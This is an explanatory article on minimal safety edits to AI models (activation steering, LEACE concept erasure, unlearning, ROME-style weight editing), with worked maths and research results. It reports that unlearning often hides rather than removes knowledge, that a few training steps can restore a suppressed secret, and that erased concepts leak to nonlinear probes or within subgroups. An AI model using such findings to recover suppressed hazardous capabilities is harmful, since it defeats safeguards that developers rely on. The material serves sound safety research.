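# Least-change interventions in AI safety: steering, unlearning, output filtering and decoding

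## What a least-change intervention is

A least-change intervention is an edit that makes an AI model satisfy a stated safety condition while changing the model as little as possible. The condition may be that the model's text stays below some level of toxicity, or that the model can no longer answer questions about a hazardous subject. Developers apply such edits to finished models because retraining a large language model from scratch for every fault would cost far too much. These interventions include steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs; unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen material; and filters that block or alter a model's output.

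A small edit may also be shallow. A model can stop giving an answer but still hold everything it needs to give it, and a little further training may then bring the answer back. The main dispute about these methods is whether an edit removes a capability or only hides it, and part of the dispute depends on what "small" means.

### Weights, activations and next-token probabilities

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. It does this using its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. GPT-2 Small, tiny by present standards, has 124 million of them. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which uses its own weights to compute a new vector from the old one. The vector at a given layer for a given token is called an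 activation. Unlike the weights, activations change with each prompt. The model uses the last activation to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, write the model as a chain of functions, one per layer, and sort methods by where they intervene. Weight-based methods change the functions themselves, activation methods change the inputs to those functions, and decoding methods change only the output probabilities. A weight edit stays in the model for every later prompt, whereas an activation edit lasts only while it is being applied. For this reason, *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey of control theory for language models, lists activation control as temporary.

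Unlearning also needs two collections of data. The forget set holds the material whose influence should be removed, and the retain set holds material on which the model should behave as before. For example, in *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small models the birth cities of invented people. The forget set covered 48 of these people, and the retain set covered another 60.

### The general form

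Call the original model M₀ and an edited candidate M. A least-change intervention solves the problem

minimise D(M, M₀) subject to M satisfying C,

where D is a measure of distance and C is the safety condition. The designer still has to decide what to edit, how to measure distance and what exactly to require. Two methods can both be "minimal" and have almost nothing in common once these decisions differ.

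Cheng and Amo Alonso edit activations, measuring the change by the ordinary length (norm) of the vector they add and requiring a probe's score to stay within chosen limits. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as toxicity, from an activation. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*, pose the same kind of problem for weights. They look for the smallest change to a layer's weights that keeps the layer's output at least a set distance from the vectors of forbidden concepts. They also try the reverse, limiting the size of the weight change and making refusals as likely as possible within that limit, which doesn't guarantee a particular level of safety.

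Unlearning fits the form less neatly, because its ideal is a different model from the original. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, defines the task as finding the output distribution closest to that of a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Developers seldom have this reference, because unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. Many algorithms therefore lower performance on the forget set and penalise change on the retain set. A common penalty is the KL divergence between the edited and original models' next-token probabilities, which measures how far one distribution is from the other. The original model thus substitutes for the missing reference wherever behaviour should stay the same. Because a penalty discourages change without strictly limiting it, these algorithms solve a softened version of the problem.

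The wording of the condition matters as much as the distance. A limit on a probe's score guarantees only that score. Cheng and Amo Alonso found that their probes classified held-out text with about 90% accuracy for toxicity and about 80% for sentiment, so an activation can satisfy the limit and still lead to toxic text. They can prove that the activation ends up in the allowed region, but extending that guarantee to the finished text requires further, stricter assumptions.

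### Projection onto a half-space

The simplest case has an exact, one-line solution. Let x be an activation, w the vector of the probe's weights, and w·x the score, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score must not exceed a limit c. The activations that meet this condition fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The task is to find the shortest vector δ for which w·(x + δ) ≤ c.

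If the score is already within the limit, the shortest correction is no correction, and δ = 0. Otherwise, split δ into a part that runs along w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles leaves the score unchanged and only adds length, so the best correction has none. Moving a distance t against the direction of w lowers the score by t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the norm of w. The score has to fall by w·x − c, so t = (w·x − c)/‖w‖, and the full correction is

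δ = −[(w·x − c)/‖w‖²] w.

This replaces x with the nearest point that satisfies the limit, an operation called projection. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove the formula with a lower limit as well as an upper one, and for probes that convert the raw score into a probability. *Genesis Steering* (2026) contains the same geometric argument, that the shortest path to the boundary between two classes of activation is perpendicular to that boundary.

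For an activation x = (3, 1), a probe w = (0.6, 0.8) and a limit of 1, the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which is 1.6 too high. Because w has norm 1, the correction also has length 1.6 and is −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.96, −1.28). The edited activation is (2.04, −0.28), and its score is 1.224 − 0.224 = 1, which is the limit. Lowering only the first entry would also work, but it would take a shift of about 2.67.

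The activation (1, 0) has a score of 0.6, so the projection doesn't change it. Some steering methods add the same vector to every activation, even those whose scores are already within the limit. Adding (−0.96, −1.28) would lower this harmless activation's score to −1, and it would lower a score of 4 only to 2.4, still well above the limit.

So far, a shift of a given length has counted the same in every direction. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each direction by how strongly the model's activations use it on ordinary text, so that disturbing a heavily used direction counts for more. The paper's method also holds the length of the activation constant and requires an exact degree of alignment with a target, but the small example can show the effect of weighting without those conditions. Suppose that a squared shift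 in the first entry counts four times as much as one in the second. The smallest correction to (3, 1) under this weighting ends at about (2.67, −0.75). Both this correction and the plain projection meet the limit exactly. The weighted correction is longer in ordinary distance, 1.78 against 1.6, but its weighted sum of squared shifts is smaller, 3.5 against 5.3.

### Origin in control engineering

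Engineers used this idea to control aircraft and robots long before anyone applied it to language models. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the theory to the 1940s, when Nagumo established the conditions under which a moving system is certain to stay inside a given set of states. The modern version is a safety filter, a component that sits between a controller and a machine. The controller proposes an action, and the filter selects the nearest action that keeps the machine safe. The paper's formulation uses a barrier function (a numerical safety margin) to express the safety condition as a single linear inequality on the action. If there are no other limits on the action, the solution is again a projection onto a half-space.

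The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

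Its designers ranked preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering, because one pilot indicated that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The system flies one fixed manoeuvre rather than computing the nearest safe action, and it keeps its interference small by waiting until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. So even in control engineering, "least change" may refer to how small a correction is or how rarely it happens.

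Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that redesigning a well-tuned controller each time a constraint changes is impractical, and that a separate filter avoids this. The same argument applies to a language model that took months to train. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes applying safety filters to generative AI, and gives the example of a filter that amends an assistant's cooking advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Cheng and Amo Alonso explicitly take their method from optimal control.

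In control engineering, a safety filter guarantees only that the quantities it constrains stay within their limits. Choi (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, shows that the machine's other internal states can grow without bound even while the filter meets this guarantee.

### Why designers prefer small edits

Researchers usually hope that a model close to the original will keep the original's abilities. Cheng and Amo Alonso treat closeness to the original activations as a proxy for text quality. Nguyen and colleagues tested a related assumption on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Across six benchmarks, accuracy fell as their weighted measure of disturbance rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. This result supports the weighted measure on one model, but it doesn't justify the same confidence in the unweighted length of a change.

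Small edits also take little compute. A closed formula such as the half-space projection needs no optimisation while the model is generating text, and Nguyen and colleagues put the overhead of their more elaborate procedure at 0.9% to 4% when the model runs. Limits are also easy to write down. Another engineer can check a rule such as "The toxicity probe may not exceed this value at these layers" line by line, which is hardly possible with a model after weeks of extra training.

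Minimising change also carries a risk, because an optimiser can block the last step of a behaviour and leave the machinery behind it intact if that requires less change. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) illustrates this with a model that reports which attributes are present in an input. Training it to stop reporting attribute B while still reporting A shrinks its output for B. The small output could mean that the model has lost B, or that a slight change would let it recognise B again. Deeper edits can also damage A, because if A and B share a direction inside the model, a linear edit that removes B's direction removes A's too.

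### Suppression and removal

Comparing the edited model with one that never had the capability distinguishes removal from suppression. An edit removes the capability if the edited model recovers the behaviour no more easily than the other model would acquire it. If the behaviour stops but comes back more easily than that, the edit has suppressed it. This definition depends on results, whereas Ren and colleagues classify methods by their designers' intent. Their survey discusses evidence that many methods intended for removal work like suppression in practice. Which outcome a developer needs depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require removal, while suppressing the output may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge.

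Kaleem compared three kinds of model. The first learned the birth cities of all the invented people. The second, the retrained reference, never saw the cities of the 48 people in the forget set. The third learned every city and then went through unlearning with its lower layers frozen, so that the facts were certain to survive there. When asked for the forgotten cities, the frozen-layer models and the reference failed about equally often, so a model's failure to state a fact is no evidence that the fact was removed. On a scale where 0.5 means that a test cannot tell two models apart and 1 means that it always can, behaviour scored 0.51 to 0.58, probes on the last layer scored 0.81 to 0.89, and a relearning test scored 0.65 to 0.80. The relearning test retrains a model briefly on some of the forgotten facts and checks whether others return.

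The internal tests sometimes disagree. When Kaleem applied two standard unlearning algorithms to the larger model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the resulting models looked close to the never-taught reference under probing. Relearning still distinguished them from the reference, clearly for one algorithm (0.82) but only modestly for the other (0.58 to 0.61). By the definition above, both algorithms had suppressed the facts, though the evidence is weaker for the second.

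Some suppressed skills keep a larger head start than others. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compares models that once had a skill with models that never received training in it. To learn to close rings in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text, the models without earlier training needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens. For English subject–verb agreement, they needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many, so in some runs the earlier training gave no advantage.

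Whether an edit lasts also depends on the kind of further training. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that an edit had suppressed came back after one to three training steps on the secret itself, and a probe could recover it perfectly throughout. Fifty steps of training on ordinary text from the same domain did not bring it back. An edit of this sort survives routine updates, but anyone who has the secret, or something like it, to train on can undo it.

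Comparison with a never-taught model also exposes the opposite fault, which is suppressing the answer too much. A model that was never trained on facts about a person should not rank that person's true birth city below other cities. Kaleem's reference version of Qwen3 gave the true city an average log-probability of −11.4, which is low because the model had no information about the answer. The frozen-layer models gave it about −70. They had learned to avoid the right answer, which is itself a trace of the knowledge. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports the same pattern on TOFU, a benchmark built on fictitious authors. At matched levels of forgetting, methods that lower the answer's probability ended at a KL divergence of 0.7 to 1.2 from the retrained reference, while methods designed to restore the earlier distribution ended at about 0.1.

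### Small in weights, large in behaviour

The number of weights an edit changes, and even their size, is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a handful of individual weights to zero in OLMo-7B, which has seven billion. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Four other models collapsed in the same way. In five more, where the researchers chose the weights by size alone, zeroing them had no measurable effect.

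Simple algebra shows that a large change in weights can also leave a network's behavior unchanged. Suppose a small network has one input x and two hidden units, and its output is 1·σ(3x) + 2·σ(−3x), where σ is any fixed function that the network applies to each unit. Swapping the two units, each with its incoming and outgoing weight, gives 2·σ(−3x) + 1·σ(3x), which is the same sum in another order. But the list of weights changes from (3, −3, 1, 2) to (−3, 3, 2, 1), a distance of about 8.6. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general derivation for a two-layer network, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends it to the layers of modern language models. A hidden layer with d units allows d! such reorderings, and *Model Merging* (2026) explains that this is why two networks that compute the same function can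 lie far apart in weight space.

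## Proofs about editing activations

Swapping two hidden units changes a network's list of weights but not its output, so distances between weights are hard to interpret. Distances between activations are easier to interpret because, when a model's weights are fixed, its later layers always use the same coordinates for an activation. Preventing linear probes from detecting a concept is a common task, and researchers have proved exactly which edit is the smallest that does this. The proof covers only linear probes, a single layer and averages over a whole dataset, and experiments have found cases outside those limits where the concept remains.

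### Directional ablation

To find a concept's direction, a researcher runs the model on examples that contain the concept and on examples that don't, such as toxic and polite texts, and records the activations at one layer. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, define the steering vector as the difference between the two averages:

s = E[h | C = 1] − E[h | C = 0].

Here h is the activation, E denotes an average, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Adding a multiple of s to an activation strengthens or weakens the concept. Directional ablation tries to remove it altogether. It scales s to length 1 and replaces h with

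h − (h·s)s.

The product h·s measures how far the activation extends along s, so subtracting (h·s)s leaves no component in that direction. With s = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), the product is 2.6 and the ablated activation is (1.44, −1.08). Directional ablation sets the component along s to zero in every activation, whereas the half-space projection changes only activations whose score breaks a limit. Because directional ablation is linear, developers can build it into the model's weight matrices at suitable layers, and the edited model runs at its original speed.

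### The LEACE theorem

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the smallest edit to activations that prevents linear probes from detecting a concept. *LEACE* (2023) derives the edit from the condition that every entry of the edited activation has zero covariance with the concept's label. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. If the label records only whether the concept is present, the condition means that the average edited activation must be the same with the concept as without it.

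An activation that meets this condition "linearly guards" the concept, which means that no linear probe can predict Z better than a constant guess. A linear probe computes b + w·x, so its average output over a group depends only on the group's average activation, which the condition makes the same for every group. With a convex loss (a penalty that curves upwards, such as squared error), the average penalty over a group is never lower than the penalty on the group's average output. Replacing the probe's varying outputs with their common average therefore never increases the loss. The paper also proves the converse, that if the averages differ, some linear probe predicts Z better than the constant guess.

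The theorem applies only to convex losses, so it doesn't cover accuracy. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 in 90% of toxic texts and −9 in the rest, while in polite texts it is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so the condition holds. But a rule that labels a text toxic whenever the entry is positive is right 90% of the time. A probe that minimises a convex loss would give every text the same score here and fail to detect the pattern. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

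Many edits satisfy the covariance condition. LEACE is the one with the smallest expected squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖², among edits of the form r(x) = Px + b. The solution is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P_c W (x − μ),

where μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening. P_c is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

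The formula is simpler to derive for a single concept. Let v be the vector of covariances between the activation's entries and Z, and let Σ be the activation's covariance matrix. Subtracting (a·(x − μ))v from x cancels the covariance with Z exactly when a·v = 1. Among the vectors a that satisfy this equation, the one that minimizes the variance of a·x gives the smallest edit, and it is a = Σ⁻¹v / (v·Σ⁻¹v).

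### A worked example

Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated entries with mean zero and variances 4 and 1, so Σ = diag(4, 1), and that v = (1, 1). For example, the concept could be present half the time, with label 2 when present and −2 when absent. The average activation would then be (0.5, 0.5) with the concept and (−0.5, −0.5) without it.

Directional ablation removes the component along (1, 1) by subtracting (x₁ + x₂)/2 from both entries. This is the orthogonal projection, and its expected squared change is 2 × ¼ × (4 + 1) = 2.5.

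LEACE also subtracts a single number from both entries, but that number is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, where a₁ + a₂ = 1. The variance 4a₁² + a₂² is smallest when a = (0.2, 0.8), so the entry that varies less gets most of the weight. The expected squared change is 2 × (0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1) = 1.6. For the activation (2, 1), directional ablation gives (0.5, −0.5) and LEACE gives (0.8, −0.2).

Both edits erase the concept linearly because each leaves a fixed vector times x₁ − x₂, whose covariance with the concept is 1 − 1 = 0. The vector is (0.5, −0.5) for ablation and (0.8, −0.2) for LEACE.

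Giving the directions different weights changed the smallest correction in the half-space example, but it doesn't here. Both edits subtract a multiple of v, so a new weighting multiplies their sizes by the same factor, and LEACE's edit is still the smaller one. The theorem extends this to every distance that comes from an inner product, so for linear erasure it largely doesn't matter how we measure "small".

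LEACE makes the smallest change on average, but it can change a particular activation more than ablation does. Ablation leaves (1, −1) unchanged because that activation has no component along (1, 1), while LEACE turns it into (1.6, −0.4), which is longer. In early experiments for *LEACE*, such growth made activations diverge at certain layers of some models until the output was no longer a number. *LEACE* fixed this by blending in some of the orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise have grown.

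The size of the edit also mattered in a full language model. The researchers removed part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that had no correction for the mean. Because both methods target the same labels, much of the projection's larger loss must come from damage to other information. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

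### When directional ablation is the smallest edit

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that directional ablation coincides with LEACE when activations are standardised, that is, have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Whitening then leaves the activations unchanged, so the LEACE formula reduces to h − (h·s)s. The worked example does not meet this condition because its variances are 4 and 1, which explains the gap between 2.5 and 1.6.

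A non-zero mean widens the gap between directional ablation and LEACE. Ablation subtracts the whole component along s, including the part that every activation shares, which carries no information about the concept. If the mean in the example were (3, 0), the expected squared change would rise from 2.5 to 7 for ablation and stay at 1.6 for LEACE. Ordinary training does not force activations to be standardised, so ablation usually changes them more than necessary. Its advantage is that it needs only two averages, whereas LEACE needs the full covariance matrix. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 samples to estimate that matrix and 1,000 to estimate how a pair of concepts covaried with the activations.

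MidSteer replaces one concept with another. It finds the smallest edit after which the activations covary with the first concept as they originally did with the second. If the second concept never occurs, the target covariance is zero and the method reduces to LEACE. An older approach, subtracting 2(h·s)s, reflects activations across a plane and so swaps the concepts in both directions. Using it to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL also broke prompts for motorcycles. A score for how well the images matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9, whereas with MidSteer it stayed at 70.7.

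On Llama-2-7B-chat, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while a score for unrelated concepts barely changed (8.46 to 8.48). The reflection-based method at the same nominal strength left toxicity at 0.380 and lowered the unrelated score to 3.11. These results used a strength of 5, but the theorem's condition holds only at a strength of 1, so the optimality proof doesn't apply to this edit and the evidence for the toxicity reduction is experimental.

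### Acting only below a threshold

Another way to keep an edit small is to leave alone any activation that already meets the condition. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) do this in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* for models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Their method, BRACS, tracks how strongly the model attends to the image as it writes. In 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 28% of the object words with the lowest attention scores named something that wasn't in the image, compared with 9% to 12% of those with higher scores.

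BRACS uses attention scores from before the step that converts them to proportions, which keeps the average score a linear function of the activation, g·x. The smallest correction that lifts this score to a threshold τ is

θ = [max(τ − g·x, 0) / ‖g‖²] g,

apart from a tiny constant that the method adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This is the half-space projection again, with a lower limit instead of an upper one.

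The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 47.8% to 40.0% when the model always chose its most likely next token. The captions still mentioned most of the real objects, though recall fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. On yes-or-no questions about objects that often appear together, raising the threshold from −5 to −3 made corrections more frequent and cut accuracy from 83.7% to 79.8%, below the uncorrected model's 83.6%.

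Even at the better threshold, BRACS intervened at an average of 13.5 of the 16 layers it monitored, so it seldom left the model unchanged. The proof also covers only how much the model attends to the image, not which parts of the image it attends to. In one caption, the model correctly identified a mouse and a keyboard but put the mouse on the wrong side.

### Nonlinear probes

Linear guardedness makes the average activations of the classes equal but can leave their spread unchanged. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is 1 or −1 in toxic texts and 3 or −3 in polite ones, with each sign equally common. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe learns nothing, but a probe that squares the entry separates the texts perfectly.

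He and colleagues measured how much this matters on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with labels such as "smiling". For each of 85 pairs of attributes, they used LEACE to hide one attribute in the outputs of four image models. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, or chance, as the theorem guarantees. The guarantee is not exact for new photographs, where linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554. Small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903, so an audit limited to linear probes would have found almost no trace of an attribute that was still easy to read.

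Some erasers are designed to block nonlinear probes too. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to turn each activation into a code, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's value. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is statistically independent of the concept, no probe of any kind can read the concept from the code, and the code keeps all the other information. But training may not reach this ideal, and the proof assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept. When the concept is correlated with other information, as gender often is with profession, perfect erasure and perfect preservation are not both possible.

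*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the activation, unless the designer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, an activation could hold the concept in encrypted form. The paper suggests that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it.

Stronger erasure also tends to need larger edits. With the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a concept became steadily harder to recover as the eraser kept fewer dimensions. LEACE, by comparison, removes only one dimension for a single yes-or-no concept. *MANCE* (2026) tries to limit the damage from erasure by keeping edited activations within the region that natural activations occupy, and it can be added to existing erasers.

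### Concepts rebuilt in later layers

A language model's layers are nonlinear, so they can do what a nonlinear probe does. In the example with entries of 1 or −1 and 3 or −3, a later layer that computes the absolute value would turn the difference in spread into a difference in averages. A linear probe could then read the concept again, even though the eraser worked perfectly at the layer where it was applied.

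Editing one layer changes what later layers receive, so erasers that were all fitted to the original model may leave some of the concept in place when they are applied together. The researchers therefore worked through LLaMA-7B's layers in order. They fitted an eraser to the first layer, applied it, computed the next layer's activations from the edited ones, and fitted the next eraser to those.

When McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled one attention layer of a language model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), another layer compensated. This happens partly because a model rescales its final activation to a standard size before producing its output. If an edit makes the activation smaller, the rescaling enlarges whatever remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that this scaling changed in the compensating direction for 91% of the tokens examined when the researchers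 replaced a component's output with its output on other text, and for all of them when they set it to zero.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) directly measures regrowth, though of a different quantity, an interference term that appears in the activations when developers merge models. By the output, the term had grown back to 94% of its original size after erasure at layer 14, and to 84% after erasure at layer 20. A control found nothing that specifically restored this direction, which suggests that the untouched parts of the computation produced it again. A concept that a model computes along several paths could return in the same way, and a late edit leaves fewer layers in which that can happen.

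### Leakage within subgroups

An eraser can hide a concept across a whole dataset but leave it readable within parts of the dataset. He and colleagues prove that linear erasure must do this whenever the concept is associated with a task and the activations keep a linear signal for that task. In their main example, the task is to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and the concept to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. A pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

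Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a pneumothorax and 0 for the others, whether or not there is a tube. It averages 0.88 over all images with a tube and 0.11 over those without. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. One way to make them equal is to lower the score of every image with a tube by 0.77. Among patients with a pneumothorax, the score then averages 0.23 for those with a tube and still averages 1 for those without, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the score to infer whether there is a tube.

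The general result is one equation. Let q be the share of images with a pneumothorax. For images without one (subscript 0) and with one (subscript 1), let c be the covariance between the edited activation and tube status, ρ the share with a tube, and μ the average edited activation. Zero covariance over the whole dataset then implies

(1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ = −q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If tubes are more common in one group and the average activation still differs between groups, the right-hand side is nonzero, so at least one of c₀ and c₁ must be nonzero.

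In the experiment, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, so LEACE passed the usual check. But He and colleagues' strongest attack, which was given the diagnosis, reached an AUROC of 0.771 within the diagnosis groups, down from 0.870 before erasure. Most of that leakage was nonlinear, since a linear attack reached only 0.606. When the researchers fitted the eraser to the same images they attacked, the linear attack reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups. The leakage that the equation makes unavoidable was therefore present but small here.

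The loss in task performance was larger, with the AUROC of a linear probe for pneumothorax falling from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant called TC-LEACE removes the covariance within each diagnosis group and leaves the overall association between tubes and pneumothorax in place. It kept the task AUROC at 0.865 with about the same leakage within groups (0.767). On CelebA, where most attribute pairs were only weakly associated, its advantage over LEACE failed the test the researchers had fixed in advance.

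Blocking every nonlinear probe wouldn't close this gap either. Suppose a task label and a concept are independent coin flips, and the activation records only whether they match. The activation alone reveals nothing about the concept, but together with the task label it reveals the concept completely.

### Damage to correlated concepts

An edit that makes the smallest average change can still disrupt something the model needs. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this interference as the fraction of one concept's recoverability that is lost when LEACE erases another. Separating an unwanted concept from the task before applying existing erasers raised accuracy for the worst-served group by an average of 21.9 points, with similar leakage.

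Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint to the optimisation to protect the task. Their method, now known as SPLINCE, makes the smallest edit that removes all covariance with the concept and leaves the covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. In the worked example, suppose the task label has covariance (1, 0) with the activation.

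| Eraser | Edited activation | Expected squared change | Covariance of first entry with task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | (0.5, −0.5) × (x₁ − x₂) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| LEACE | (0.8, −0.2) × (x₁ − x₂) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| SPLINCE | (1, 0) × (x₁ − x₂) | 2.0 | 1 |

LEACE makes the smallest edit, but a later layer that reads the first entry would receive a task signal a fifth weaker. SPLINCE makes a larger edit to preserve the full signal. All three outputs depend on the activation only through x₁ − x₂, so they contain the same information. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained on any of them, without a penalty on its weights, would make identical predictions. The choice of eraser therefore matters most when the rest of the model stays frozen, as it normally does when a language model is edited. SPLINCE doesn't prevent leakage within subgroups, because it preserves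 the task signal and the equation above therefore applies in full.

Other methods protect a list of concepts by adding a penalty for disturbing them. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) criticise this approach in image generators, where the edit changes weight matrices that process the activations for each concept. The standard formula minimises the total squared error over the concept to erase and the concepts to keep, so the solution may leave some error on every concept. They prove that when a protected concept overlaps with the target by a factor λ, after adjustment for the other concepts in the list, the edit disturbs the protected concept at least λ times as much as it changes the target.

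For example, let the target be (1, 0) and the protected concepts (0, 1) and (1, 1), and suppose the edit should change the output by 1 for the target and by 0 for the other two. The least-squares solution is the linear map (2/3, −1/3), which changes the output by 2/3 for the target, by −1/3 for the first protected concept and by 1/3 for the second. This edit minimizes the total squared error, but it erases the target incompletely and disturbs both protected concepts.

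Zhang and colleagues instead require the edit to have no effect on the protected concepts, and then erase as much of the target as that allows. This works if part of the target lies outside the span of the protected concepts. In the small case, (0, 1) and (1, 1) span the whole plane, so any edit would affect at least one of them, and the target stays.

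## Proofs about editing weights

When the inputs to protect span every direction, as in the last example, no change to a weight matrix can keep the outputs for all of them the same, so a designer has to choose which outputs stay exactly fixed and which may change slightly. Researchers have solved this problem exactly for a single matrix and for some networks much simpler than a language model, and approximately for a small step away from a model's original weights. None of these proofs shows that an edited language model matches one trained without the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed three families of gradient-based methods and found none that meets this standard in practice.

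### Rank-one knowledge editing

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), changes one fact at a time. It treats a weight matrix W in a middle layer as a lookup table. The key is a vector k that identifies the subject of the sentence, and the value Wk carries facts about that subject. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes an average key for "Space Needle" over short texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", while penalizing changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".

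The last step is a least-change problem. ROME looks for the change Δ to the matrix that solves

minimise E‖Δk‖² subject to (W + Δ)k* = v*,

where k* is the subject's key and the average runs over keys from ordinary text. The paper writes the objective as the total error in the stored values, which amounts to the same thing if W already stores them as well as a linear map can. The solution is

Δ = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*·C⁻¹k*),

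where C is the average of kkᵀ, estimated from Wikipedia text. The new fact holds exactly, and all other outputs stay as close as possible to their old values on average.

The vector C⁻¹k* / (k*·C⁻¹k*) has the same form as the one in the LEACE formula. Suppose C = diag(4, 1), the key k* is (1, 1), and the output is a single number that must rise by 1. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is (0.5, 0.5), which disturbs other outputs by a mean square of 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. ROME's change, (0.2, 0.8), is longer (0.82 versus 0.71) but disturbs other outputs by a mean square of only 0.8.

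The paper's experiments on GPT-2 XL also tested a simple limit on weight changes. They used CounterFact, a benchmark for replacing true facts with false ones. Ordinary fine-tuning carried the new fact over to 87.9% of paraphrased prompts, but the model passed only 40.4% of the tests on neighbouring subjects. Limiting how far any single weight could move raised the score on neighbouring subjects to 70.3% but cut the score on paraphrases to 48.7%, so the model had often learned a particular wording rather than a fact. ROME reached 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbouring subjects, where the unedited model scored 78.1%.

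ROME's edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. An edit meant to hide a fact could therefore leave the model able to reveal it when asked in the reverse direction.

### Null-space projection

MEMIT, ROME's successor, edits thousands of facts at once. It gives up the exact constraint and minimises the squared error on the new facts plus the squared disturbance to old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead turned the protection of old facts into a hard constraint. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of the facts to preserve. If ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, and the matrix returns exactly the old values. To meet this condition, AlphaEdit multiplies each candidate change by a matrix P that projects onto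 the null space, the set of directions at right angles to every preserved key. It then minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖².

The first term fits the new facts, whose keys and values are K₁ and V₁. The second protects the keys Kₚ of earlier edits, and the third keeps the change small.

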